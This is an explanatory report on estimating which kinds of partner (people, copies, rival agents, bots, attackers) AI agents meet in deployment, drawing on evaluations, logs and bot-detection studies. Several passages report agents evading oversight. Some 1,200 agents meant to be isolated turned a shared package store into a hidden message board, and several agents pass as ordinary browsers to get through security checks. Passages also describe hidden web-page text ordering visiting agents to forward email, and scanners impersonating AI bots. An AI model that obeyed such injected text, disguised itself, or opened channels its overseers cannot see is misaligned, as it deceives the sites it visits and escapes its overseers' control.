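# Estimating the Mix of Partners AI Agents Will Meet in Deployment

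## What the partner mix is and how it changes an agent's score

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal someone has set. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents browse websites, write and run code, answer email, bargain over prices and make payments. Much of this work involves someone or something on the other side, called the agent's partner. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) gives an everyday example. An agent can now put groceries in a cart and pay for them, and the retailer, its partner, decides whether to allow it.

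An agent's partner mix is the share of its encounters that it has with each type of partner. The same agent can do well with one type and badly with another, so its average score depends on how often it meets each. A test can measure how the agent does with a given type, but how often it will meet that type has to be estimated separately, and most published tests use an assumed figure instead.

### Five types of partner

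- A person. An agent interprets for a traveller at a hotel desk, and the clerk is the partner.
- A copy, meaning another running instance of the same underlying model. Two colleagues each ask Claude to handle the sale of a used bicycle, one as seller and one as buyer, and the two Claudes haggle.
- A rival agent, which runs on another developer's model. A travel agent built on Google's Gemini asks a hotel's booking assistant, built on an OpenAI model, for a late checkout.
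- A scripted bot, an automated program that follows fixed rules and uses no general-purpose AI model to decide what to do. The checkout page that rejects an expired card is one.
- A malicious partner, a person or program that enters the encounter to defraud, hijack or harm the agent or its principal. A fake shop that collects card numbers is one, and so is a web page with hidden text that orders visiting agents to forward their owners' email.

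The principal is not on this list. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" broadly to include Anthropic, the business that deploys Claude and the user who types to it. A customer who chats with a shop's support agent is a principal in that sense, but a partner mix counts the customer as a partner because the agent works for the shop.

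A bigger problem with the list is that it mixes two questions. Person, copy, rival and script describe what a partner is, while malicious describes what the partner, or whoever runs it, intends. All four kinds can be malicious. For example, a con artist is a person, and a fraud ring can run its scams on the same model that the victim's agent uses. An analyst who sorts by both questions at once will count the con artist twice, and the shares will add up to more than 100%. Anthropic sorts the other parties to a conversation into humans, agents and plain content, and separately allows Claude to treat an agent with suspicion once that agent shows ill intent.

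A usable list therefore needs a rule that puts every partner in exactly one class, and the simplest rule is to check intent first. A partner that intends to defraud, hijack or harm is malicious, whether it is a person, copy, rival or script. Every other partner is classed as one of those four. Hard bargaining does not count as malice, so a rival agent that pushes hard on price is still a rival. Because this rule hides which attackers are people and which are copies, it makes sense to record both intent and type for each partner and merge them only when computing the shares. The rule defines the correct class for each partner, but that class can be hard to determine in practice, since partners often do not announce what they are and detectors make mistakes.

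Even then, some partners don't fit neatly into one class. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace, without human approval of any deal. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A Haiku agent and an Opus agent are not copies of each other, because they are different models, and they are not strictly rivals, because they have the same developer.

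Prices suggest that facing a weaker sibling model differs from facing a copy. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, against $18.63 between two Opus agents. Those averages may cover different goods, but for the same item Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. It is reasonable to count siblings with the rivals but label them separately, so that a reader who disagrees can move them.

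The opposite worry is that two instances of one model may behave so differently that "copy" is too coarse a class. The evidence is split. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no statistically significant difference to whether it sold or at what price, once the analysis allowed for asking prices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a very large difference. Models wrote strategies for games in which each player gains by holding back and everyone loses if all do. In one such game, strategies that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote under instructions such as "altruistic" cooperated 68% of the time, compared with 8% under instructions such as "selfish". Those instructions bore directly on the choice the game posed, while Anthropic's market was a friendly one among office colleagues. So a single class for copies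 is probably fine for small purchases and a poor idea where the result depends on whether the other side cooperates.

### What counts as one encounter

An encounter is one interaction between an agent and a partner, counted in a stated unit such as a request, a conversation or a transaction. The choice of unit can completely change the estimated mix.

Suppose an agent is shopping for a second-hand bicycle. It loads 40 web pages, 38 from ordinary sites that run on fixed software and 2 from a fake shop that steals card numbers. It holds 3 conversations: one with a bike shop's assistant that runs on the same model as the agent, one with another shop's assistant that runs on a different developer's model, and one with a private seller. It makes 1 purchase, from the private seller.

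| Partner | Share of 40 page requests | Share of 3 conversations | Share of 1 purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Copy | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Rival agent | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Scripted bot | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious partner | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Any of the three columns can be right, but the unit has to match the result the evaluator cares about. If that result is money saved per purchase, the weights are shares of purchases. If it is the risk that a page hijacks the agent, the weights are shares of page requests, and the relevant number is the 5% that is missing from the purchase column. Pooling all 44 events would be more or less wrong, because the resulting 86% share for scripted bots mostly reflects how many pages the agent loaded.

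The same effect distorts comparisons between agents and people. According to Search Engine Land, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that a person doing a task might visit five websites while an agent might visit 5,000. He meant these figures as an illustration, not a measurement. If one person and one agent each did the same task at those rates, the agent would make 99.9% of the visits but do only half of the tasks.

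An agent can split a job among helpers that are copies of itself and collect their answers. If a log counts every such hand-off as an encounter, it will fill up with copies. Anthropic treats the coordinating Claude as the principal of its helpers. On that view, the agent and its helpers are on the same side of the encounter, so it is cleaner to leave the helpers out of the mix, or at least count them separately.

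### The average-case score

Write p_k for the share of an agent's encounters that falls to partners of type k, and v_k for the agent's average result against that type, both in the same unit. The average-case score is

S = Σ p_k × v_k

or in words: multiply each result by how often it comes up, and add.

Suppose every partner an agent meets is either a copy of it or a rival. Agent A scores 3 with copies and 1 with rivals, and agent B scores 2 with both. If a share c of A's partners are copies, A averages 3c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 2c, while B averages 2 whatever its mix. A therefore scores higher than B only if copies make up more than half of A's partners. Without any change to either agent, A averages 1.6 and scores below B at 30% copies, but averages 2.4 and scores above B at 70%.

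The estimate of the mix only needs to be accurate enough to show which agent scores higher. An error of 10 percentage points in c changes A's score by 0.2 and doesn't affect B's. A rough survey that puts c between 10% and 35% is enough to choose B, but even a careful one that puts it between 45% and 55% is not enough to choose between the two agents. Effort is best spent estimating the shares of the partner types where the agent's results differ most. An agent that does equally well with every type needs no estimate.

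Even a rare type of partner can change an agent's average score substantially if encounters with it have extreme results. Suppose an agent saves its principal $2 in an ordinary encounter and loses $150 whenever it meets a malicious partner. It breaks even when about 1.3% of its encounters (2 in 152) are with malicious partners. At 1% it earns 48 cents per encounter on average, and at 2% it loses $1.04.

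How much an agent's score varies with its partners depends on the task. *PopGen* (2026), which studies how to train agents to cooperate with strangers, includes a baseline agent trained by self-play, meaning it played with copies of itself. In one test environment, this agent scored 1.60 with the partners it had trained with and 1.01 with unfamiliar ones. In another, it scored 0.78 with its training partners and 0.81 with unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who had tested only the second environment would have concluded that the partner mix could be ignored.

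### Each agent has its own mix

There is no single partner mix for "AI agents" in general, because an agent's own popularity enters into it. Picture 30 agents that meet at random, 24 of them running on model X and 6 on model Y. An X agent has 29 possible partners, of which 23 are copies, or 79%. A Y agent also has 29, of which 5 are copies, or 17%. Both live in the same population. If X does well with its own kind and Y does badly with X, their scores will reflect that as much as any difference in skill. (Real agents do not meet at random, and getting from market shares to meeting chances takes more work than this.)

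An agent's own behaviour also affects its partner mix. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) models a rule called Out-For-Tat, under which two agents stay together only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise, the agent draws a new partner from the population. A partner who stays is more likely to be cooperative than a newly drawn one. An agent that cheats therefore keeps drawing new partners, while one that cooperates gradually gets more cooperative partners, so a log of one agent's partners would not accurately describe the other's. Shops that admit some agents and turn others away have a similar effect.

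### When partners come in groups

The formula for S assumes that each partner contributes to the score independently of the others. This assumption holds for two-party encounters but can fail badly in larger ones.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five commercial models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability that the experimenters set. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time. With five copies and one Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in 11 of 30 games.

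Replacing one Flash-Lite player with Qwen lowered the group's success rate from 100% to 37%. For each remaining Flash-Lite player, only one partner in five had changed, so the mix went from 100% copies to 80%. Flash-Lite contributes almost exactly its fair share of 2 per round, which leaves no margin, and Qwen contributes 2 for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the last. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20, which contribute more than their share, had no trouble with the same partner.

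In such cases the sum has to run over whole tables instead of single partners, as Huynh and colleagues do. They measure a model's average payoff at a table with one copy of it, with two, and so on up to six, then weight each payoff by the chance of landing at such a table. In the population of 30, with Flash-Lite as X and Qwen as Y, the chance that all five of a Flash-Lite player's tablemates are copies is (23 × 22 × 21 × 20 × 19) / (29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25), or 28%. So although 79% of its possible partners are copies, 72% of its tables contain at least one Qwen. Quoting the 79% alone would make the agent look much safer than it is.

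The experiment also includes scripted partners, and results against them vary as widely as against any other partners. When five scripted partners always contribute the maximum, the pool reaches its target without help, so an agent does best by contributing nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 4.5 units per game against these partners. Grok 4.20 contributed about 33 of its 40 units, half of them after the pool had reached its target.

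### The mix inside published evaluations

Any test of an agent against other agents has a partner mix, even if no one chose it carefully. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this in *CoopEval*, writing that in games where the players' interests partly conflict, an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four such games, with and without devices meant to support cooperation, and scored them against more than one population.

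Their "Mean" metric averages a model's payoff over all match-ups, which amounts to a population where each of the six models has a one-sixth share. Their "Fitness" metric is a model's payoff against the population that would result if users moved to the models that do better. That population starts from the same equal shares and goes through 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, a standard model of imitation and selection. Each step multiplies a model's share by a factor that rises exponentially with its payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to one. With their learning rate of 0.1, if one model earns one unit more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10% per step.

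The two metrics can rank the same model very differently. In the public goods game, three players choose how much to put into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally, so everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In the version with contracts, the agents first propose payments to one another that depend on what each player does, and vote on the proposals. Tewolde and colleagues plot one run of this game in which Qwen3-30B is second best in the uniform population and second worst in the final one. In their averaged results, it falls less, from first place with 1.78 to third with 1.47.

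A payoff of 1.78 is more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player, and since contracts only move money between players, the extra must have come from the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice under contracts, averaged 0.85 in the uniform population, less than if nobody had contributed, though with a wide margin of error. Qwen lost its lead when the mix of partners changed.

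The choice of population also changes what we can conclude from the benchmark about cooperation in general. Letting the same players meet repeatedly brought the six models 59% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation in the uniform population and 99% of the way in the population after selection.

Neither population is a forecast of the partners an agent will meet in deployment. The uniform one gives Gemini 3 Flash a third of the weight, because the model appears twice among the six, once with extended reasoning and once without. Deviation ratings, a third metric in *CoopEval*, avoid this problem because adding duplicates of a model doesn't change the ranking they produce. For the same reason, they cannot give an average-case score, which depends on how many duplicates there are.

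The population after selection looks more like a prediction, but it depends heavily on the simulated users' options and how they meet. Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy higher-scoring set-ups, in games with no contracts or communication. In a public goods game, welfare settled at 65% of the attainable range in groups of four. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare settled at 4%. Huynh and colleagues found that selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least, in a population of six, but favoured Flash-Lite in a population of 30 at moderate and high risk. I expect a forecast built on any one of these simulations to carry over its assumptions about group size unnoticed.

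Setting the partner mix on purpose predates language-model agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested agents that had learned by trial and error in small simulated worlds. They placed these agents among a "background population" that the agents had never met in training. The tested agents outnumber the background agents in resident mode, and the reverse is true in visitor mode. Another test fills every place with copies of a single agent to show what happens when everyone behaves the same way. The score is an average over the tested agents only. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, kept the two modes and expanded the suite to more than 250 scenarios.

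Leibo and colleagues motivate the design with a maker of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and their share may change from day to day. The visitor score measures performance in the first situation and the resident score in the second. A firm that expected its cars to be in the minority for 90% of their driving would multiply the visitor score by 0.9 and the resident score by 0.1, then add the results. It would have to get those weights from somewhere other than the test.

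Some newer evaluations control the mix of partners more tightly. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a contest in which language-model agents play social and strategic games, offers later entrants a frozen pool of top-ranked agents from its 2025 round. The pool favours strong players that rarely cause errors, so that games do not end in forfeits. This allows clean comparisons between entrants, but it leaves out the weak, careless or broken partners that most deployed agents will meet.

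The alternative is to report results at many mixes without committing to one. Willis and colleagues did this for groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, varying the split between cooperative and selfish strategies and drawing 200 groups at each split. In their public goods game, welfare among strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini collapses when the cooperative share is around 40%, while welfare among strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite does not collapse even in all-selfish groups. Someone with an estimate of the mix can look up the result at that mix, and someone with only a range can check whether it includes the collapse.

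## Sampling the agent's own deployment logs

The most direct evidence about an agent's partners is the record of its past encounters in its deployment logs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a log can contain: prompts and user messages, the model's replies and reasoning, its calls to tools such as a web browser, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

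The partner can appear in different parts of this record. When a shop's support agent chats with a customer, the customer is the partner and writes the user messages. When an agent emails a hotel for a traveller, the traveller writes the user messages, and the partner is the hotel, whose reply appears as the output of an email tool. Counting who wrote the user messages therefore doesn't give the partner mix.

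### Who can see which part

Usually no single party sees everything.

| Party | What it sees | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, when another firm's software calls its model | Each request, with the conversation so far and the tool call | How requests join into one job, and what the firm does with the result |
| Model developer, in its own agent product | Whole sessions | Sessions in anyone else's product |
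| Business that runs the agent | Whole jobs, plus its own customer and order records | What is behind a partner's messages, unless the partner discloses it |
| Website or shop | The requests that reach it | The agent's instructions and its encounters elsewhere |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two of these views. Through its API, which other firms' software uses to call a model, the company sees traffic from thousands of customers but cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions. In Claude Code, its own coding agent, it can follow whole sessions, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software work.

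The business that runs the agent is in the best position to estimate the mix, though it too lacks some information. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions are split between the model provider and the software wrapped around the model, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

### Labelling records that staff may not read

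Logs contain private email, medical details and card numbers, so a developer often can't let its staff read them. Anthropic instead has Claude read each sampled record and answer fixed questions about it, with an option such as "not inferable" when the record doesn't give enough information to answer. The system then groups similar records into clusters and drops any cluster with too few records or customers, so that staff work with totals and cluster descriptions.

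A model can also recognize wording that a keyword search misses. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of the cases where an agent had refused a task, because models refuse in many ways. Partners vary at least as much in how they describe themselves, and some don't describe themselves at all.

Staff can't reread the records, so they need another way to check the labels. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compared the model's labels with automatic measurements. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. Partner labels are harder to check this way, because no automatic measurement records whether a person or a program wrote an email. The next section covers the resulting errors.

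The minimum cluster size protects rare customers by hiding them, but it would also hide rare partners.

The agent's partners have to be labelled before the text is removed from the logs. *TraceLab* (2026), a public record of coding-agent sessions, keeps timestamps, token counts and the length of each message, but drops the text of user messages and tool results. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), which studies how servers should store agents' context between calls, uses only aggregate metadata from production traffic. Such data can show how often agents call tools and how long they run, but not who they were dealing with.

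### The stratified estimate

An agent meets different partners in different kinds of work, so it makes sense to sample each kind (a stratum) separately and then combine the results. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the unit, as described earlier, and a period long enough to cover weekends and month-ends.
2. Divide the work into strata, such as coding, customer support and buying.
3. Draw a random sample of records from each stratum.
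4. Label the partner in each record, checking intent first as described earlier.
5. Weight each stratum's result by its share of all encounters.

Write W_h for the share of all encounters that falls in stratum h, and p_hk for the share of the sampled records in that stratum whose partner is of type k. The estimate for the whole agent is

p_k = Σ_h W_h × p_hk

and, if n_h is the number of labelled records in stratum h, its variance is approximately

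Var(p_k) = Σ_h W_h² × p_hk × (1 − p_hk) / n_h

Suppose an analyst labels 400 records in each of three strata and wants to estimate the share of partners that are AI agents, counting copies and rivals together.

| Stratum | Share of encounters | Agent partners in the sample | Contribution to the total | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 2% | 1 point | 19% |
| Support | 20% | 5% | 1 point | 7% |
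| Buying | 30% | 30% | 9 points | 74% |

The total is 11%. Its standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about 9.4% to 12.6%.

Without the weights, the analyst would have estimated the share of agent partners at 12.3%, from 148 agents in 1,200 records. That is too high because coding, where agent partners are rare, makes up half the work but only a third of the sample.

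Buying causes most of the uncertainty, so more of the labelled records should come from it. The most efficient split of 1,200 records makes each sample proportional to W_h × √(p_hk(1 − p_hk)), here about 335 for coding, 208 for support and 657 for buying. This narrows the interval only slightly, to 9.6–12.4%. Equal samples are a reasonable default for an analyst who doesn't know the rates in advance.

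Correlation between records can matter more than the split. The variance formula assumes that records are independent, but one customer may run the same job with the same supplier all week. Suppose each sample of 400 consists of 10 records from each of 40 customers, and the correlation between records from the same customer is 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the interval widens to between 8% and 14%. Taking one or two records each from many more customers avoids most of this increase.

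The other problem is that the labeller can't classify some records. If 15% of the buying records are unclear and 30% of the rest involve agents, the true share of agents in buying could be anywhere from 25.5% (if none of the unclear records involve agents) to 40.5% (if all of them do). The overall share then lies between 9.7% and 14.2%, before any sampling error. Leaving out the unclear records means assuming that they resemble the others, which is doubtful if some are unclear because the partners conceal what they are.

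A stratified estimate is also easy to update. Sorting records by type of work takes little effort, and a developer can often do it for all its traffic, but identifying the partner takes more work. An analyst can therefore refresh the weights often and the labels occasionally. If buying grows from 30% to 40% of encounters and coding's share falls by the same amount, the total rises to 13.8%, which is outside the original interval, even though nothing has changed within any stratum.

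Anthropic's study of coding sessions found a shift of this size. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. New weights correct for such a shift, but if the rates themselves change, for example because more shops start to answer buyers with agents, only new labels can correct for the change.

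### What developers have published

Anthropic's autonomy report of February 2026 is based on the broadest published log study. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API traffic and had Claude label each one. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

These are shares of tool calls, so long jobs count for more, as Anthropic warns. In the *TraceLab* data, the average session has more than 9 user requests of about 11 tool calls each, or around 100 calls. If every coding job took 100 calls and every other job took 5, coding's half of the calls would come from about 5% of the jobs. An evaluator who wants to weight strata by jobs or purchases cannot use coding's 50% share directly.

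Anthropic also found that 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. This human is usually the agent's principal, who gives it instructions or approves its actions, so the figure doesn't measure the share of partners who are people. When an agent books a restaurant table, the diner who asked for it is the human in the loop, whether a waiter, a web form or another company's voice agent takes the booking. The figure is also an upper bound on human involvement, because when Anthropic checked the labels, it found that Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This happened partly because a transcript can contain a person's words merely as material, such as a message that the agent has to moderate.

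The newer study, from June 2026, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. It classifies the type of work, who made which decisions and whether the session succeeded, but not who else the agent dealt with. One of its nine types of work is directing other agents or automated pipelines. Most of these agents are presumably the user's own helpers, not partners.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a log study that records who the counterparty was. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that contact between agents is about to increase and could exceed contact involving people, but its evidence comes from experiments, and the company says it is very uncertain what such contact looks like at scale. In principle, the gap would be easy to narrow, because the labelling model already reads each tool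 call in context and could also identify the counterparty. It would still miss partners that don't reveal themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a business can't enforce disclosure, since an undeclared agent can use the channel meant for people.

### GitHub as a public log

The best public substitute comes from GitHub, where programmers store code and propose changes to one another's projects through pull requests. Anyone with access can comment on a pull request before the project accepts or rejects it, and the comments and account names stay on record.

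Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). Of these, 61% received no review. Of the 12,975 that did, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. AI accounts wrote 72% of the 39,122 comments.

How often these agents met a person depends on what is counted. People took part in 41% of the reviewed requests but only 16% of all requests, and they wrote 28% of the comments. The 28% is too high for a partner mix because many of those comments were commands, such as telling an agent to fix a failing test, and someone who gives an agent orders is acting more like its principal than its partner. Removing commands to agents and automated systems leaves 18% of the comments, which include short remarks such as "thanks"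 as well as real criticism.

The average also hides large differences between products. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that pull requests by GitHub's Copilot received an average of 1.31 comments from people and 1.25 from bots, while those by OpenAI's Codex received 0.05 from people and 0.02 from bots. A firm that deploys Codex would learn little about its own agent's reviewers from Copilot's record.

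Agents can affect each other by commenting, but also by working on the same files at the same time. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) compares the two channels in 33,105 agent-written pull requests from 2,731 projects, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. There were 42,600 "contending pairs", meaning two requests that were open at the same time and changed at least one of the same files. Coding-agent accounts posted 4,674 messages on requests they had not written, about one for every nine contending pairs.

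This suggests that most contact ran through shared code, but the evidence is weaker than the ratio makes it look. Russo had decided to call shared code the main channel only if the ratio of messages to pairs was below 0.1. It was 0.110, which he describes as only suggestive. Counting generic automation accounts, such as those that report test results, raises the number of messages to 26,225 and the ratio to 0.616.

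Counting pairs also gives more weight to shared code than to messages. If 100 open requests all change the same file, they form 4,950 pairs, while 100 agents that each post one comment produce 100 messages. A pair is also only an opportunity to interact. One agent may correct a typo in a file while another rewrites a function there, and neither has to read the other's work. About 45% of the pairs share only non-code files, such as documentation and configuration.

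Who was counted matters even more for a partner mix. Every request in the data came from an agent, so the pairs can't show how often an agent's work overlaps with a person's. Only 698 of the 42,600 pairs, or 1.6%, connect requests from different products. The other 98% may not be encounters between copies, because the data include the product but not the running instance or its model. The same engineer may also have launched both agents in a pair, which would put them on the same side. Pairs from different products are rare partly because all the agent-written requests came from a single product in 2,503 of the 2,731 projects.

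Clustering can greatly widen the margin of error, as it did for Russo. He resampled whole projects, since requests within a project are related, and got a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.233 for the ratio. If every message and pair had been independent, the interval would have been roughly 0.107 to 0.113.

### Asking the people who run agents

Researchers who can't access deployment logs can survey the people who built the agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 67 respondents who said whom their agent mainly served, 52% named employees, 40% outside customers, and only about 8% other software.

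The survey asked about end users, who are partners in some deployments and principals in others. Outside customers are mostly partners, but an employee who asks an agent to chase a supplier's invoice is usually the principal, and the answer doesn't include the supplier, who is the partner. At most, the survey suggests that customer-facing agents, around two-fifths of the sample, mainly met people in 2025. It doesn't support a claim that 92% of agents' partners are people.

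The answers also aren't weighted by volume. Some of the systems served hundreds of users and others more than a million a day, but each counts once. The 8% is five systems out of 67, and even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 3% to 16%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through events, an online course and their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. For someone without logs, a more useful survey would ask each practitioner how many encounters their agent had last month and who was on the other side.

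### What logs miss

A log records only the channels that someone thought to record. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Russo notes that a project's version history would not have shown this use of the store, and he recommends treating a connection missing from the records as unknown rather than absent. An agent can also look like a person in the log if it comments through an engineer's own account, which three of the five coding products in his data use to submit changes.

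Logs can also include encounters that weren't real. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. A tester playing an attacker would count as a malicious partner despite intending no harm. The business that ran the test can remove it from the data, but an outside analyst usually can't.

A deployment log records only the encounters of people who have used the product so far, and early users differ from those who come later. Software engineers adopted agents first, and an agent that edits code mostly deals with files and scripts, while one that shops or negotiates deals with sellers. Habits also change with experience. People new to Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Since the number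 of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, an average over all sessions would have changed even if no individual's habits had. Stratifying by user experience as well as type of work accounts for this shift, but it can't supply records for kinds of user who have not yet arrived.

Deployments that a developer can't observe are harder to account for. Anthropic's API sample leaves out agents that run on other companies' models and any human review that customers add afterwards. Its study of coding sessions covers only interactive use and leaves out automated runs, which the company says are a substantial share of activity. Agents that run unattended seem more likely than most to exchange messages with other programs, so a partner mix based only on interactive sessions probably understates the share of agents and scripted bots.

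## Telling partner types apart and correcting the errors

Some labels in a stratified estimate are wrong, and a larger sample doesn't lower the error rate. A labeller that mistakes a third of AI agents for people will keep doing so however many records it labels. To adjust for these errors, the analyst needs to know how often each signal leads to a wrong label, and in which direction.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. A detector of AI agents with a sensitivity of 0.60 misses 40 of every 100 agents. If its specificity is 0.98, it also flags 2 of every 100 partners that aren't agents.

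The two sides of an encounter have different signals for identifying each other. A shop whose assistant chats with visitors can see their network addresses and how they move around the site. An agent that emails a supplier gets back only text.

### Names and signatures

Requests to a website normally carry a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. A program can send another program's name instead, or a browser's. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case of each from the security firm Cequence.

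Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and ended in errors. This was credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk to see which still work. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits counted by Cequence across five industries that week. An analyst who pooled the two and sorted them by name would have mislabelled about three visits in five.

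A real agent passed for a person on the sites of a large telecom carrier. In September, one day after a big consumer platform released its personal agent, the carrier's sites began to receive a new kind of automated traffic, which grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed the extra security check, reviewed bills, looked up trade-in offers and put devices in carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

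A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but this traffic went from almost none on it to around 98% in about 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of cloud browsers. Cequence's client let the traffic continue under monitoring because more than 270,000 of its transactions had scored as automated but not malicious. A count by name would have classified all of those transactions as human.

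Impersonation is rare in some traffic. TechIntelPro reports that DataDome, another bot-detection firm, found the highest rate, nearly 2.4%, in requests claiming to come from PerplexityBot, the web crawler of the search company Perplexity. But an average like that is a poor guide to the rate at one site during an attack. It also doesn't show how few impostors may be behind many names. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a single scanner that posed as 32 different bots.

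A cryptographic signature makes impersonation much harder. Under an emerging standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature isn't evidence that the visitor is a person. A valid signature identifies the operator but not the model, since one operator may run several, and it doesn't rule out a customer using the agent for fraud.

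Few agents can be identified this way so far. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found no verified identity disclosure in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026. An agent that gives its true name without signing its requests probably counts as undisclosed, because Arkose Labs describes self-disclosing agents as those that publish their network addresses and sign their requests. Other agents do pass for something else, such as Muse, Meta's personal agent, which appears as a Chrome browser.

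If verified disclosure were used to detect legitimate agents, it would have a sensitivity of 0.023 and a specificity close to 1. Each verified session would represent about 43 agent sessions. The true number could be higher, because Arkose could only count agents it had recognised by other means.

### Browser traits and behaviour

A website can also examine a visitor's browser and watch what the visitor does. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a decoy website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per agent, then trained classifiers to identify each visitor.

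A classifier using browser traits such as screen size, fonts and operating system had an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines the share of labels that are correct and the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Most of these traits describe the machine rather than the agent. On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use had identical traits, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas, the most common agent with those traits in its training data. People were easy to tell from agents partly because the students used their own computers. An agent running on its owner's laptop would be much harder to tell from the owner.

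Some agents don't use a browser. Cequence (2026) describes agents that send requests directly, often from home internet addresses and with valid logins. The scripts that collect browser traits never run, so there are no traits to compare.

Detection based on behaviour worked far better in the decoy experiment, with an F1 of 0.999. Three of the agents paste text into forms, and Manus presses successive keys about 1.4 milliseconds apart, while people type much more slowly and irregularly. Wang and colleagues' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one.

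That score probably overstates how well the method would do on live traffic, because the classifier was tested on the same seven agents and three tasks it had learned from. The traits can also change with a line of instruction. Claude switched from pasting to keystrokes when the experimenters asked it to. People can also be mistaken for agents. The network company Akamai found that its false positives tended to be people who opened a page, clicked one link and left, which is a common way to use a website.

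Suspicious behaviour is an even weaker sign of bad intent. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions by an agent called Instinct as medium or high risk because the agent used techniques associated with attackers, but Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack. An analyst who used the risk score as the label would have classified nearly all of Instinct's sessions as coming from malicious partners.

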